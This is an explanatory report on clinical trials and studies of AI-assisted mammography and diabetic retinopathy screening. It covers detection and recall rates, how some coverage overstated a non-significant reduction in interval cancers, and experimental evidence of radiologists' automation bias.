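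An AI that serves as an extra reader leaves ordinary double reading in place. In the live part of GEMINI, two humans read each mammogram and settled any disagreement without seeing the AI's result. The result appeared only when the AI had recommended recall and the humans had not. Experts reviewed those 1,345 examinations, recalled 55 women and found 11 cancers. A trial at Leeds Teaching Hospitals is testing a similar arrangement. According to its entry in the public ISRCTN register, half of the eligible women are randomly assigned to have the AI read their mammogram in addition to two human readers.

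Because the human readers have already decided, the absence of an AI flag cannot lead them to drop a suspicion. The main burden is false alarms. Reviewers in GEMINI rejected about 96% of the AI's flags, and most reviews took no more than 30 seconds. A reviewer who sees that many false alarms could start to dismiss flags too quickly, which would be algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. Readers might also become less careful if they know that the AI will check their work. GEMINI was too short to settle this, and de Vries and colleagues suggest that the readers' awareness of the study may instead have improved their performance.

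### The EDITH trial

The EDITH trial (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health) compares two of these positions with standard double reading in the British breast screening programme. In November 2026, NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* announced that recruitment had begun at Cambridge University Hospitals, the first of 30 sites. BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin* had reported that five AI systems would be tested from April 2025, but the trial started later and now has four.

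The trial's ISRCTN register entry, *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), gives a target of 660,000 women. The investigators randomise by clinic day, so all women who attend the same clinic on the same day are in the same arm. Each centre runs all three arms in equal proportion and uses one AI system, which the investigators assign at random. Women learn of the trial from their invitation letter and take part unless they opt out.

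| Arm | Who or what looks first | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Control | An NHS expert | A second expert reads the image |
| AI as second reader | An NHS expert | The AI looks for cancers that the expert may have missed |
| AI for triage | The AI | One expert reads the image if the AI rates cancer as unlikely, and two read it if the AI rates cancer as likely |

In the triage arm, the experts know the AI's result when they read. Disagreements about recall go to arbitration, and so do all images with a very high AI score, even if the experts would have cleared them. The rule for high scores protects against algorithm aversion, because the first readers cannot dismiss the AI's strongest warnings on their own. It does not help when the AI gives a cancer a low score, because only one expert then reads the images, and that expert knows the AI rated the woman as low-risk.

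The University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026) states that at least two human experts will make the final decisions about cancer detection. This can hardly apply to every negative result, because in either AI arm, no second human needs to see an image if one expert and the AI both clear it. The statement makes more sense as a description of decisions to recall women.

The trial has two primary outcomes, the cancer detection rate and the recall rate, and the investigators will compare each AI arm with the control arm separately. For detection, they will test for superiority. They consider at least one extra cancer detected per 1,000 women clinically meaningful, which matches the difference seen in MASAI. For recall, they will test for non-inferiority, meaning that an AI arm has no more than two extra recalls per 1,000 women. They chose this limit after consulting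 researchers and representatives of patients and the public.

With about 220,000 women in each arm, these margins correspond to about 220 extra cancers and 440 extra recalls. One extra cancer for every two extra recalls would be a much better ratio than in ordinary screening, where most recalls are false alarms. An AI that found many more cancers by recalling many more women could therefore pass the detection test and fail the recall test.

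The investigators will count every woman in the arm to which her clinic day was assigned, even if the AI cannot read her mammogram, for example because she has breast implants. These women receive standard double reading, and including them will show what the AI adds to the whole programme, not only to the mammograms it can read. In GEMINI, by comparison, the AI could not read about 10% of the examinations, and the reported improvements do not apply to those women.

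The main analysis will come before the interval cancers are known, so it can show whether the AI arms find more cancers but not whether they miss fewer. The final analysis will follow once women have had another round of screening or more than three years of follow-up, and it will matter most for judging omission errors.

Reader behaviour and performance is one of 12 secondary outcomes. The register entry lists the AI vendor, the AI threshold, batch length, time on task, reader experience and reading volume among the factors investigators will examine. Batch length and time on task could reveal whether readers change their behaviour during a session. The entry does not mention how often readers follow the AI when it is wrong, but the design would let investigators estimate the AI's influence. In the second-reader arm, the expert reads before the AI's result is used, while in the triage arm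 the expert already knows that result. Investigators could compare how often experts in the two arms flagged images with equally low AI scores. If experts who knew the score flagged fewer, and more interval cancers followed among the women they cleared, over-reliance would be a likely explanation.

For a short period after a centre joins, two experts will read mammograms in the standard way but may also consider the AI's result. The University of Warwick describes this as a chance to check the set-up and let experts become familiar with the results. They will therefore enter the trial with some experience of the AI, which could lead them to trust it as easily as to question it.

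The UK's Royal College of Radiologists welcomed the trial under the headline *Real potential but not a quick fix*. Its president, Stephen Harden, said the research could show how AI can safely act "as a second pair of eyes" and increase capacity, but that patients were already waiting too long for results. In his statement, carried in LBC's *NHS invites first women to breast cancer screening using AI*, he said that more than a fifth of breast radiologists were due to retire by 2030 and that their number had grown by an average of only 2% in the past five years.

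NHS England hopes that most images will need only one specialist, which would free hundreds of radiologists and other specialists for other work. If the service then lost or reassigned its second readers and later data on interval cancers proved disappointing, the shortage of specialists would make it hard to return to double reading.

### One radiologist, with AI

In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so there is no second reader for AI to replace. AuntMinnie's *AI mammography leads to no significant benefits in single-reader study* notes that this limits what American clinics can learn from European trials, which took place where double reading was standard. PRISM, a large American trial led by the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) and UC Davis, tests AI as an aid to a single reader.

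PRISM aims to include 400,000 screening examinations at six regional health systems. According to the registration in UCSD's *A Randomized Controlled Trial Comparing Screening Mammography With and Without Assistance*, the trial randomises individual examinations. Within minutes of the mammogram, an automated system switches the AI on or off with equal probability. Radiologists do not know whether an examination has AI until they open it, and they cannot sort their work by AI score or add the AI to an examination assigned to go without it. In the German study, by contrast, radiologists chose when to use the AI, so differences in how they used it could have distorted the comparison.

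When a radiologist in PRISM opens an examination with AI, a one-page report appears first. According to BiotechHunter, which reproduces the registration, the report rates the overall risk as elevated, intermediate or low, marks suspicious regions and gives each lesion a score from 1 to 100. The radiologist can switch off the marks and ignore the AI, but will already have seen its conclusion before examining the images. In EDITH's second-reader arm, by contrast, the human reads first. Anchoring would also have more serious consequences in PRISM, because no second reader or arbitration panel checks the radiologist's decision.

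Randomising by examination lets the investigators compare each radiologist's results with and without AI, and track how they change with experience. The design has a drawback if using the AI also changes how radiologists read without it. A radiologist used to the AI's marks might search less thoroughly without them, which would worsen the results without AI and make the AI look more useful than it is. EDITH could have a similar problem if the same experts read for all three arms.

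PRISM has the same two primary outcomes as EDITH, and its investigators will also use cancer registries to count interval cancers. UCLA Radiology's *UCLA leads $16 million PRISM trial testing the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the investigators will survey radiologists about their trust in the AI and whether they may rely on it too much or too little. Surveys can measure attitudes, but radiologists who defer to the AI without noticing will not report it, so the comparison of actual readings will be more informative.

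Hannah Milch, one of the investigators, explains why the trial is needed by pointing to older computer-aided detection software. By 2016, more than 90% of American imaging centres were using it, although large studies had found that it increased recalls and made diagnosis less accurate. The experiments that supported its approval had not predicted its effect in everyday practice.

### Decisions without a clinician

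Diabetic retinopathy is the main disease for which regulators have authorised AI to give a screening result without a clinician. In this field, "autonomous" means that no physician interprets the image when the patient is tested. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* explains that the AI identifies patients who need a specialist but does not make the final diagnosis.

The first such system was IDx-DR, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised in April 2018. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* describes the study behind that decision. The researchers enrolled 900 people with diabetes but no history of retinopathy at primary care clinics, where trained operators ran the AI system. For comparison, certified photographers took more detailed photographs and scans of the retina, which a specialist reading centre graded. The AI had to detect "more than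 mild" retinopathy, defined by a standard severity scale or by the presence of diabetic macular oedema, a swelling of the central retina.

The AI had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%, above the trial's targets of 85% and 82.5%. The sensitivity is less certain than the specificity, with a 95% confidence interval of 81.8% to 91.2%. The AI could analyse the images of 96.1% of participants, so about one in 25 would have needed another kind of examination.

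In the trial, 23.8% of participants had more than mild retinopathy. In a similar group of 1,000 patients with usable images, the AI would correctly flag about 208 patients with the disease and miss about 30. It would also flag 71 patients without the disease and clear the other 691. As in the Mumbai programme, a specialist would see the patients flagged by mistake but not those the AI missed. The missed patients would make up about one in 24 of the 721 people told they did not need a referral. A later test could still find their disease if they returned for one before losing vision.

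By December 2026, the FDA had authorised at least four such systems:

- LumineticsCore is the current name of IDx-DR. Its maker, in Digital Diagnostics' *LumineticsCore*, states that it gives the patient a diagnostic report without a physician's evaluation.
- EyeArt, from the company Eyenuk, was the second, and returns a report in under 60 seconds, according to American Academy of Ophthalmology's *Autonomous diabetic retinopathy screening system*.
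- AEYE-DS also works with a handheld camera. Retinal Physician's *FDA Clears AI Device for Portable Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* gives a sensitivity of 92–93% and a specificity of 89–94% in two studies.
- iPredict-DR, from iHealthScreen, received clearance in 2026. Fierce Biotech's *IHealthScreen nabs FDA nod for AI-backed dx to spot mild diabetic retinopathy* reports the company's claim that health workers with minimal training can use it, and Revenio (2026), which makes the camera, describes it as designed for primary care.

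European clinics have a wider choice. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Medical Devices for Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in the European Union* (Grzybowski and Jin, 2026) reviews 13 autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that held the EU's CE certification in October 2025, including one from Remidio, which makes the software that outreach workers use in Mumbai.

In an American clinic, a nurse or medical assistant may take the photograph without interpreting it. AEYE Health (2026) describes a process that takes less than a minute, in which the result goes straight into the patient's medical record and a positive result alerts the ophthalmology department. A doctor who later opens the record is unlikely to notice a false negative unless the patient reports symptoms, because it looks the same there as a correct negative.

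In a breast screening trial in Córdoba, Spain, Elías-Cabot and colleagues tested a similar division of work. As OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* explains, AI automatically labelled low-risk mammograms as normal, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. Radiologists also read all 31,301 examinations in the standard way, so the researchers could see which cancers the AI strategy would have missed. ScreenPoint Medical, which makes the software, reports in *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026) that the AI strategy missed 11 cancers and standard reading missed 54. The AI strategy left radiologists with 36% of the examinations to read but raised the recall rate from 4.8% to 5.5%. ScreenPoint states that neither its FDA clearance nor its CE certificate covers using the software without a radiologist.

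*Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* found that AI could clear an average of 42.3% of chest X-rays without a human, with an average sensitivity of 97.8%. At that sensitivity, the AI would wrongly clear about one in 45 abnormal X-rays.

In the German study, Eisemann and colleagues also calculated that the detection rate would hardly have changed if nobody had read the examinations the AI tagged "normal". One explanation is that radiologists can add little to the AI's assessment of these examinations. Another is that they had stopped looking for cancer in them, since they spent a median of only 16 seconds on each. The calculation cannot distinguish between these explanations because it includes only cancers that screening found, not those that a more careful reader might have noticed.

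## Does AI-supported screening find more disease in real programmes?

Computer-aided detection, the older mammography software, did well in experiments but disappointed in clinics. The FDA approved it in 1998 after promising studies on selected mammograms. Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, raised its payments for the software in 2002. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015) report that radiologists were using it for 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms by 2008, and put its cost at more than $400 million a year.

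Seven American facilities that adopted the software between 1998 and 2002 found about as many cancers afterwards (4.20 per 1,000 mammograms) as before (4.15). Over the same period, their specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% and their biopsy rate rose by almost 20%.

Those facilities were new to the software and still used film. Lehman and colleagues later compared 495,818 digital mammograms read with the software and 129,807 read without it. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms either way. Among the 107 radiologists who read mammograms both ways, sensitivity was 83.3% with the software and 89.6% without it. Lehman and colleagues advise caution about this result because it comes from a subgroup, but it fits an earlier experiment in which radiologists more often passed over a visible lesion if the software had not marked it. Even on the most optimistic estimate of the software's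 benefit, a radiologist had to dismiss between 2,000 and 4,000 false marks for each extra cancer found.

### The MASAI trial

The Swedish MASAI trial provides the best evidence that newer software does better in practice. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four screening sites to AI-supported reading or standard double reading.

*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, reports that in the AI arm, one radiologist read each examination with a risk score of 1 to 9, and two read each examination with a score of 10. They always knew the score. They looked at each image first without the AI's marks and then, if the score was at least 8, with them. They were told to recall the 1% of women with the highest scores unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. The same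 16 radiologists read for both arms and rolled a die before each session to decide which arm to read, so a difference between the arms is unlikely to reflect better radiologists in one of them.

The results for all participants come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) and the final analysis, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and Josefsson, 2026).

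| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Recalls | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists in the AI arm found 76 more cancers, a 29% increase, with only seven more false alarms and 44% fewer readings. With the older software, even in the best case, radiologists had to dismiss thousands of false marks for each extra cancer found.

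Most of the cancers were in a small group of women with high AI scores. In an early safety analysis of the first 80,033 participants, 208 of the 244 cancers found in the AI arm were among the 7% of women with a score of 10. Two radiologists read the images of these women. Radiologists reading alone found the other 36 cancers, only six of them among the 30,464 women with scores of 1 to 7. A radiologist reading those low-scoring examinations would find about one cancer in every 5,000.

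Of the 76 extra cancers, 23 were in situ, meaning that the abnormal cells had not spread into the surrounding tissue. Some in situ cancers never spread, so finding more of them can increase overdiagnosis. About half of the extra in situ cancers were high-grade, which are more likely to become dangerous, and the number of lowest-grade cancers did not increase. The other 53 extra cancers were invasive, and most were small.

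All the radiologists worked at one unit in Malmö, and 12 of the 16 read at least 5,000 examinations a year. A programme with less experienced readers might not get the same results, particularly from single reading.

### What the 12% figure means

MASAI mainly tested whether AI-supported screening led to more interval cancers. Most women in the AI arm had only one radiologist read their mammogram, which could have led to more missed cancers. The researchers tested for non-inferiority and, because the workload was lighter, accepted up to 20% more interval cancers.

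The AI arm had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women and the standard arm had 1.76, a ratio of 0.88. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. AI-supported reading passed the test because the upper limit was just below 1.20.

The gap between the two groups was 11 interval cancers, or one for every 4,700 women screened with AI. If AI had no effect, a gap at least this large would still arise by chance about four times in ten (p = 0.41). The result would have shown that AI reduces interval cancers only if the whole confidence interval had been below 1.

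Much of the coverage nevertheless presented the reduction as established. The Lancet's news release, reproduced in McDonald's *AI-assisted mammograms pick up more cancers and reduce later diagnoses*, stated that AI-supported mammography cuts breast cancer diagnoses in the following years by 12%. The ASCO Post made the same claim in its headline, *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*, and Diagnostic Imaging (2026) wrote of "significant decreases". A European expert panel correctly described the reduction as non-significant in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

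The release also emphasised that the AI arm had 27% fewer interval cancers of aggressive subtypes (43 against 59). Gommers and colleagues present this comparison as descriptive. A rough confidence interval calculated from the two counts runs from about 51% fewer to 8% more, so chance could explain this difference too.

A real reduction in interval cancers would have been hard to detect in a trial of this size. In retrospective studies, only 20–30% of interval cancers showed highly suspicious signs on the earlier mammogram. If AI had prevented a quarter of the interval cancers, the AI arm would have had about 70 instead of 93, a difference just short of statistical significance.

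The rise in sensitivity, from 73.8% to 80.5%, was statistically significant (p = 0.031). It follows from the counts in the table:

338 ÷ (338 + 82) = 80.5%

262 ÷ (262 + 93) = 73.8%

Sensitivity can rise because screening finds more cancers, even if interval cancers hardly fall. If the AI arm had found only 262 cancers at screening and still had 82 interval cancers, its sensitivity would have been about 76%, so most of the improvement came from the extra detections.

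Random assignment should have given both arms about the same number of cancers at the start, but two years later 420 women in the AI arm had been diagnosed, compared with 355 in the standard arm. Screening with AI had found 76 more cancers, and only 11 fewer had appeared afterwards, which leaves a difference of 65. Many of these may be cancers that standard reading would have found at the next screen, in which case the AI arm should have fewer cancers in that round. Others may be overdiagnosed. Results from later rounds can help separate these explanations, and will show more about the benefit to patients than the detection rate can.

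### The PRAIM study

PRAIM, the German study by Eisemann and colleagues, took place at 12 sites and was closer to everyday practice, but it was not randomised. Radiologists chose whether to use the AI viewer for each examination, and an examination counted as AI-supported if at least one of its two readers had used the viewer to submit a report.

Radiologists' freedom to choose a viewer produced what Eisemann and colleagues call a severe selection bias. Some radiologists read the examinations tagged "normal" in the AI viewer, then switched to their usual software for the rest. They did this because the AI viewer at first couldn't enlarge all four images at once, and because notes made in one viewer did not display well in another. As a result, the AI group contained a higher share of women who were probably healthy. In that group, 59.4% of examinations were tagged "normal", against 53.3%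 in the control group.

To correct for this, the researchers estimated the probability that each examination would be in the AI group (its propensity score, *e*), given its AI tag and the radiologists who read it. They weighted each examination in the AI group by 1 − *e* and each control examination by *e*. If a pair of radiologists used the AI viewer for 90 of 100 examinations with the same AI tag, each of the 90 would get a weight of 0.1 and each of the other ten a weight of 0.9, so the two groups would contribute equally to the comparison.

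The correction greatly widened the gap in detection rates. The unadjusted rates were 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 6.0 without, but the adjusted rates were 6.7 and 5.7, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The recall rate hardly changed, at 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without. Eisemann and colleagues also tested their method on a placebo intervention, which should have had no effect, and found almost none. However, the adjustment could not account for anything a radiologist noticed in an image before choosing a viewer.

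In situ cancers made up more of the gain in PRAIM than in MASAI. Their detection rate rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000, while the rate for invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2, an increase that could be due to chance. PRAIM therefore leaves more doubt than MASAI about how many of the extra detections will benefit patients.

The AI's contribution is clearest in the safety net, an alert that appears when a radiologist clears an examination the AI rated highly suspicious. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of these alerts, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. More than a third of those recalls found cancer, compared with about one in seven recalls in the AI group overall.

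These 204 cancers amount to 0.8 per 1,000 women in the AI group, which is close to the whole adjusted difference between the groups. Eisemann and colleagues state that radiologists would have missed them without the alerts. This may slightly overstate the AI's contribution, because each alert responded to one radiologist's decision, and the other radiologist may have flagged some of the same women independently.

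Radiologists spent a median of only 16 seconds reading examinations tagged "normal". The tag may have made them hurry, but these images were also easier to judge. The researchers could not measure reading times in the control group, so there is no record of how long radiologists spend on the same kind of image without the AI viewer.

### Did radiologists rely too much on the "normal" tag?

The software analysed every woman's mammogram, including those in the control group, so researchers can compare what happened to tagged examinations when radiologists used the AI viewer and when they did not.

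| Examinations the AI tagged "normal" | AI viewer used | AI viewer not used |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Discussed in a consensus conference | 8,032 (519 per 10,000) | 5,454 (509 per 10,000) |
| Recalled | 1,905 (123 per 10,000) | 1,162 (108 per 10,000) |
| Biopsy | 82 (5.3 per 10,000) | 86 (8.0 per 10,000) |
| Cancer found | 20 (1.3 per 10,000) | 25 (2.3 per 10,000) |

Radiologists found cancer in these examinations only a little more than half as often when they used the AI viewer as when they did not. They found 20 cancers in the AI group, but would have found about 36 at the control group's rate. Over-reliance would produce this pattern, because a radiologist who trusts the tag may look for only a few seconds and miss a faint tumour that a colleague searching properly without the AI viewer might find.

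But chance could account for much of the gap. With only 45 cancers, a rough 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two rates runs from 0.31 to just under 1. One or two more or fewer cancers in either group could decide whether the difference is statistically significant.

Selection bias is a more serious problem, because the table shows unadjusted counts. Radiologists sometimes switched viewers for examinations without a "normal" tag. If they did the same when a tagged image worried them, some cancers that the AI overlooked but radiologists caught would have been counted in the control group. The two groups also differed in their radiologists and in how many women had dense breasts, which make tumours harder to see.

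The earlier rows of the table are also evidence against simple deference. Radiologists who accepted the tag without question would have sent fewer of these examinations to a consensus conference, but the AI group sent slightly more and recalled slightly more women. The gap appears only at biopsy. This may be because hurried readers still notice conspicuous but harmless features and overlook faint signs of cancer, or because the most worrying images had already moved to the other viewer. Also, for 59% of the AI group, only one of the two radiologists used the AI viewer. The other could send an examination to the conference without having relied on the AI, which would hide some of their colleague's deference.

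Eisemann and colleagues see a possible benefit in radiologists deferring to the AI's tag, but point out that radiologists still found 20 cancers the AI had tagged as normal. They also argue that the safety net limits the bias, because the radiologist makes a decision before seeing any marks.

Interval cancers should provide a better test. If they are more common among tagged examinations in the AI group than in the control group, over-reliance will be a more likely explanation, although the selection problem will remain. Even if over-reliance caused the whole shortfall of about 16 cancers, the loss would be small compared with the 204 cancers found after accepted alerts. It would still be worth preventing, because a programme could keep the safety net and change how it displays the tag.

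### Evidence from Britain and Denmark

The Scottish GEMINI study gives a cleaner estimate of what AI can add, because the human readers finished reading before anyone saw the AI's result. Ordinary double reading found 106 cancers among 10,889 women, and a review of the cases the AI flagged found 11 more. De Vries and colleagues calculate an increase of 10.4%, or one extra cancer per 1,000 women. That is similar to the gains in MASAI and PRAIM, but with only 11 extra cancers, the true figure could plausibly be from 0.5 to 1.8 per 1,000.

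Seven of the 11 cancers were invasive, and three of the other four were high-grade in situ cancers. Experts had already discussed four of the 11 women in routine arbitration and cleared them. In those cases, the AI led experts to reverse a considered decision, not just to notice an image that tired readers had overlooked.

The extra review raised the number of recalls by 11.3%. De Vries and colleagues also modelled a combined approach in which the AI replaced the second reader whenever it and the first reader both cleared a woman, while keeping the extra review. This preserved the gain in detection, left recalls almost unchanged and cut human readings by up to 31%. The extra cancers were found in practice, but the saving was simulated on the assumption that people would read in the same way after the change. Radiologists might take more care, for example, if they knew no colleague would read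 the image after them.

Google's NHS study measured the AI's accuracy on old mammograms from 115,973 women whom five services had screened in 2015 and 2016, with 39 months of follow-up. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a sensitivity of 54.1% for the AI, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader. The AI's specificity was slightly lower, at 94.3% compared with 95.2%.

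These sensitivities look low compared with MASAI's because the researchers used a stricter definition. They counted interval cancers and also cancers found at the next screen three years later, many of which no reader could have seen on the first image. When they counted only the cancers that screening had found at the time, the AI's sensitivity was 91.3%. Sensitivity can therefore be compared between studies only if they count the same cancers.

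The AI flagged 25% of the women who later developed an interval cancer, which is the result most relevant to earlier diagnosis. It marked the exact site of the tumour in only 58% of those it flagged, or about one in seven of all the women with interval cancers. For the other flagged women, a radiologist might have examined the marked area, found nothing wrong and cleared them. Researchers cannot tell from old mammograms what the radiologist would have done. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, which used images from 50,000 women at two NHS centres, examines this question at arbitration.

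The Danish Capital Region already uses AI in routine breast screening. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screens, false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%, and radiologists' reading workload fell by about a third. The false-positive result is better than MASAI's. However, these figures come from a non-randomised comparison of women screened before and after AI was introduced, so other differences between the two periods may have contributed.

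Other studies have also found increases in detection, of varying size. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study, one radiologist and an AI together found 4% more cancers than two radiologists. The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* concludes that only one randomised trial, in one country and with one AI system, has demonstrated increased detection. It recommends repeating the trial in a second health system, which Britain's EDITH trial should partly do. Outside breast screening, Sánchez finds the strongest evidence of benefit in colonoscopy, where researchers have also tested AI in randomised trials.

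Software also changes faster than trials can test it. MASAI used version 1.7 of its AI. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* found that a newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers, up from 87.1%. Under MASAI's rules, the newer version would send more of those cancers to two readers. But both versions gave the highest score to about 45% of interval cancers. An update can therefore make an AI better at recognising the cancers that people already find but no better at recognising the ones they miss.

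### What an average result can hide

A screening trial measures the combined performance of radiologists and AI. It shows the difference between two quantities:

net gain = cancers found only with AI − cancers found only without AI

The 76 extra cancers found with AI in MASAI are a net figure. AI could have helped radiologists to find 76 and led them to miss none, or helped them to find 100 and led them to miss 24. Each woman was in only one arm, so nobody knows whether her result would have been different in the other. Automation bias could lead radiologists to miss more cancers that they would have found without AI, while the net figure stayed positive.

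Google's study simulated replacing the second reader with AI and compared the results with those of two human readers for the same women. The first reader and the AI together flagged 231 cancers that the two human readers had missed, but missed 40 that the human readers had caught, a net gain of 191. The 40 losses occurred because the AI and the second reader detected different cancers. Automation bias caused none of them, because the human decisions came from old records that the AI could not have influenced. In a live programme, a first reader who deferred to the AI could add to those losses.

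Lång and colleagues write that they designed the MASAI trial to take advantage of the AI's biasing effect on radiologists. They expected radiologists to recall fewer healthy women when they knew the AI score was low, and to miss fewer cancers when they knew it was high.

After the safety analysis, Lång and colleagues concluded that the scores and marks did not seem to have caused harmful automation bias, because the false-positive rate had not changed. That is good evidence against a large increase in commission errors, since radiologists who accepted the AI's false alarms would have recalled more healthy women. It is weak evidence about omission errors, because overlooking a cancer due to its low score does not add a false positive.

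The later results on interval cancers are more informative about omissions, though they cannot rule omissions out. The AI arm is unlikely to have had more than 18% extra interval cancers, or about 17 among its 53,043 women. This limit applies to the combined effect of the AI's errors, the loss of the second reader and any deference to the AI, minus the interval cancers that AI helped to prevent.

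A further analysis of MASAI could come closer to an answer by comparing how many low-scoring cancers radiologists found with and without knowing the score. The researchers did not run the AI on the control arm's mammograms during the trial, but they planned to store all the images for later study, and could then score them with the same version of the AI. Because the trial was randomised, the comparison would avoid PRAIM's selection problem. However, a lower rate in the AI arm could result from radiologists seeing the low score or from those women having only one reader.

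Both studies also recorded radiologists' early experience with the software. Eisemann and colleagues say their data come from a learning phase and expect that radiologists may use the AI differently as they become familiar with it. Lång and colleagues warn that evidence of the AI's safety could encourage over-reliance. A radiologist who has read about MASAI's success and has since seen tens of thousands of correct low scores may examine the next low-scoring mammogram less carefully than the radiologists in the trial did.

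## How often do clinicians follow the AI when it is wrong?

Nobody has a reliable figure for routine screening. Sánchez concludes that existing studies do not establish how often, or how badly, over-reliance harms patients in practice. The evidence comes mainly from experiments in which researchers deliberately gave clinicians wrong output or picked cases that a real AI had misjudged. The best-known figures range from about 7% to 80%, partly because the researchers counted different things.

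### Early experiments with computer prompts

Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) at City University in London studied how often radiologists reading mammograms on film would miss a cancer that computer-aided detection, the older mammography software, had also missed. A British trial of the software had included too few such cancers to tell, so they assembled a new set of 60 cases for *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*. Thirty of the women had cancer, and the software had missed 20 of these cancers, either by marking nothing or by marking the wrong place.

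Twenty readers from the earlier trial read the new set with the software's prompts and recalled only 52% of the women with cancer. The researchers could not tell whether the prompts had misled the readers or the cancers were hard to see, so they asked 19 other readers to judge the same films without prompts. Those readers found significantly more cancers, and the difference was greatest for cancers the software had missed.

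The researchers added the second group later, so they could not assign readers to the groups at random. However, 12 of the 20 readers with prompts were radiologists, compared with six of the 19 without, so a lack of qualifications is unlikely to explain why the readers with prompts did worse. They did worse despite instructions to examine the films before looking at the software's output.

The same team later reanalysed the original trial, in which 50 readers had judged 180 cases both with and without prompts. The trial had found no significant average effect. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, suspected that benefits to some readers had cancelled out harm to others. They measured the difficulty of each cancer by the share of readers who missed it without prompts, and the skill of each reader by:

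discriminating ability = sensitivity + specificity − 1

The 50 readers scored between 0.37 and 0.76, where 0 means recalling women at random and 1 means making no mistakes.

Prompts raised the sensitivity of the 44 less skilled readers by 1.6 percentage points on the 45 easier cancers, most of which the software had marked, so these readers detected an average of about 0.7 more cancers each. On the 15 harder cancers, prompts lowered the sensitivity of the six most skilled readers by 14.5 points, an average of about two fewer cancers detected per reader.

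The second estimate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.4 to 25.7 points, and the researchers chose the cutoffs between groups after seeing the data. Some of the six may also have done unusually well without prompts by luck, and would then tend to do worse on another reading anyway. Povyakalo and colleagues considered this explanation and thought it unlikely to have had much effect.

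### When the AI suggests the wrong category

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (*Automation Bias in Mammography*, 2023) tested how radiologists respond to wrong suggestions. They asked 27 radiologists to give 50 mammograms a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of breast findings that helps doctors decide what to do next. For each mammogram, a program suggested a category that the researchers had chosen, but the radiologists believed it came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the program, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

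The Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) gives the size of each group. The last column applies each group's average to the 12 wrong suggestions.

| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Correct out of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% | 2.4 |
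| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% | 3.0 |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% | 5.5 |

The effect is large, but the fall of about 60 points among inexperienced radiologists combines the harm from wrong suggestions with the help from right ones, because the experiment compared the two. If, for example, inexperienced radiologists would have rated half the mammograms correctly without any suggestion, wrong suggestions would have lowered their accuracy by about 30 points and right ones would have raised it by about 30. Also, a radiologist who chose the wrong category did not necessarily choose the one the program suggested.

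A separate measure of bias gives more direct evidence that less experienced radiologists were more influenced by the program. When it suggested a category higher than the true one, inexperienced radiologists scored 4.0 on this measure, moderately experienced ones 2.4 and very experienced ones 1.2. In a screening programme, following such a suggestion could lead to a needless recall.

### When the AI misses a cancer

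Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested a real product made by Lunit. Ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, judged 60 cases without AI, then again with AI six weeks later. The software scored each suspicious region from 0 to 100 and marked those with a score of at least 10. An eye tracker recorded where the readers looked.

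The researchers chose a set of cases in which the software was often wrong. It had missed 14 of the 40 cancers and raised a false alarm on 14 of the 20 healthy women. On the 14 cancers the software missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI (about ten cancers found) to 39% with it (five or six). This comparison comes closer to measuring automation bias than the one in Dratsch's experiment, because the same people had also read the same images without AI.

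The readers' median specificity on the false alarms rose from 21% without the AI to 39% with it, although the software had marked something suspicious in every one of these healthy women. If the readers had followed the marks, their specificity would have fallen.

One explanation is that readers can check a mark more easily than the absence of one. Software that marks even mildly suspicious areas may also make unmarked areas seem safer. Readers might then ignore many of the marks but still rely on the AI when it marks nothing.

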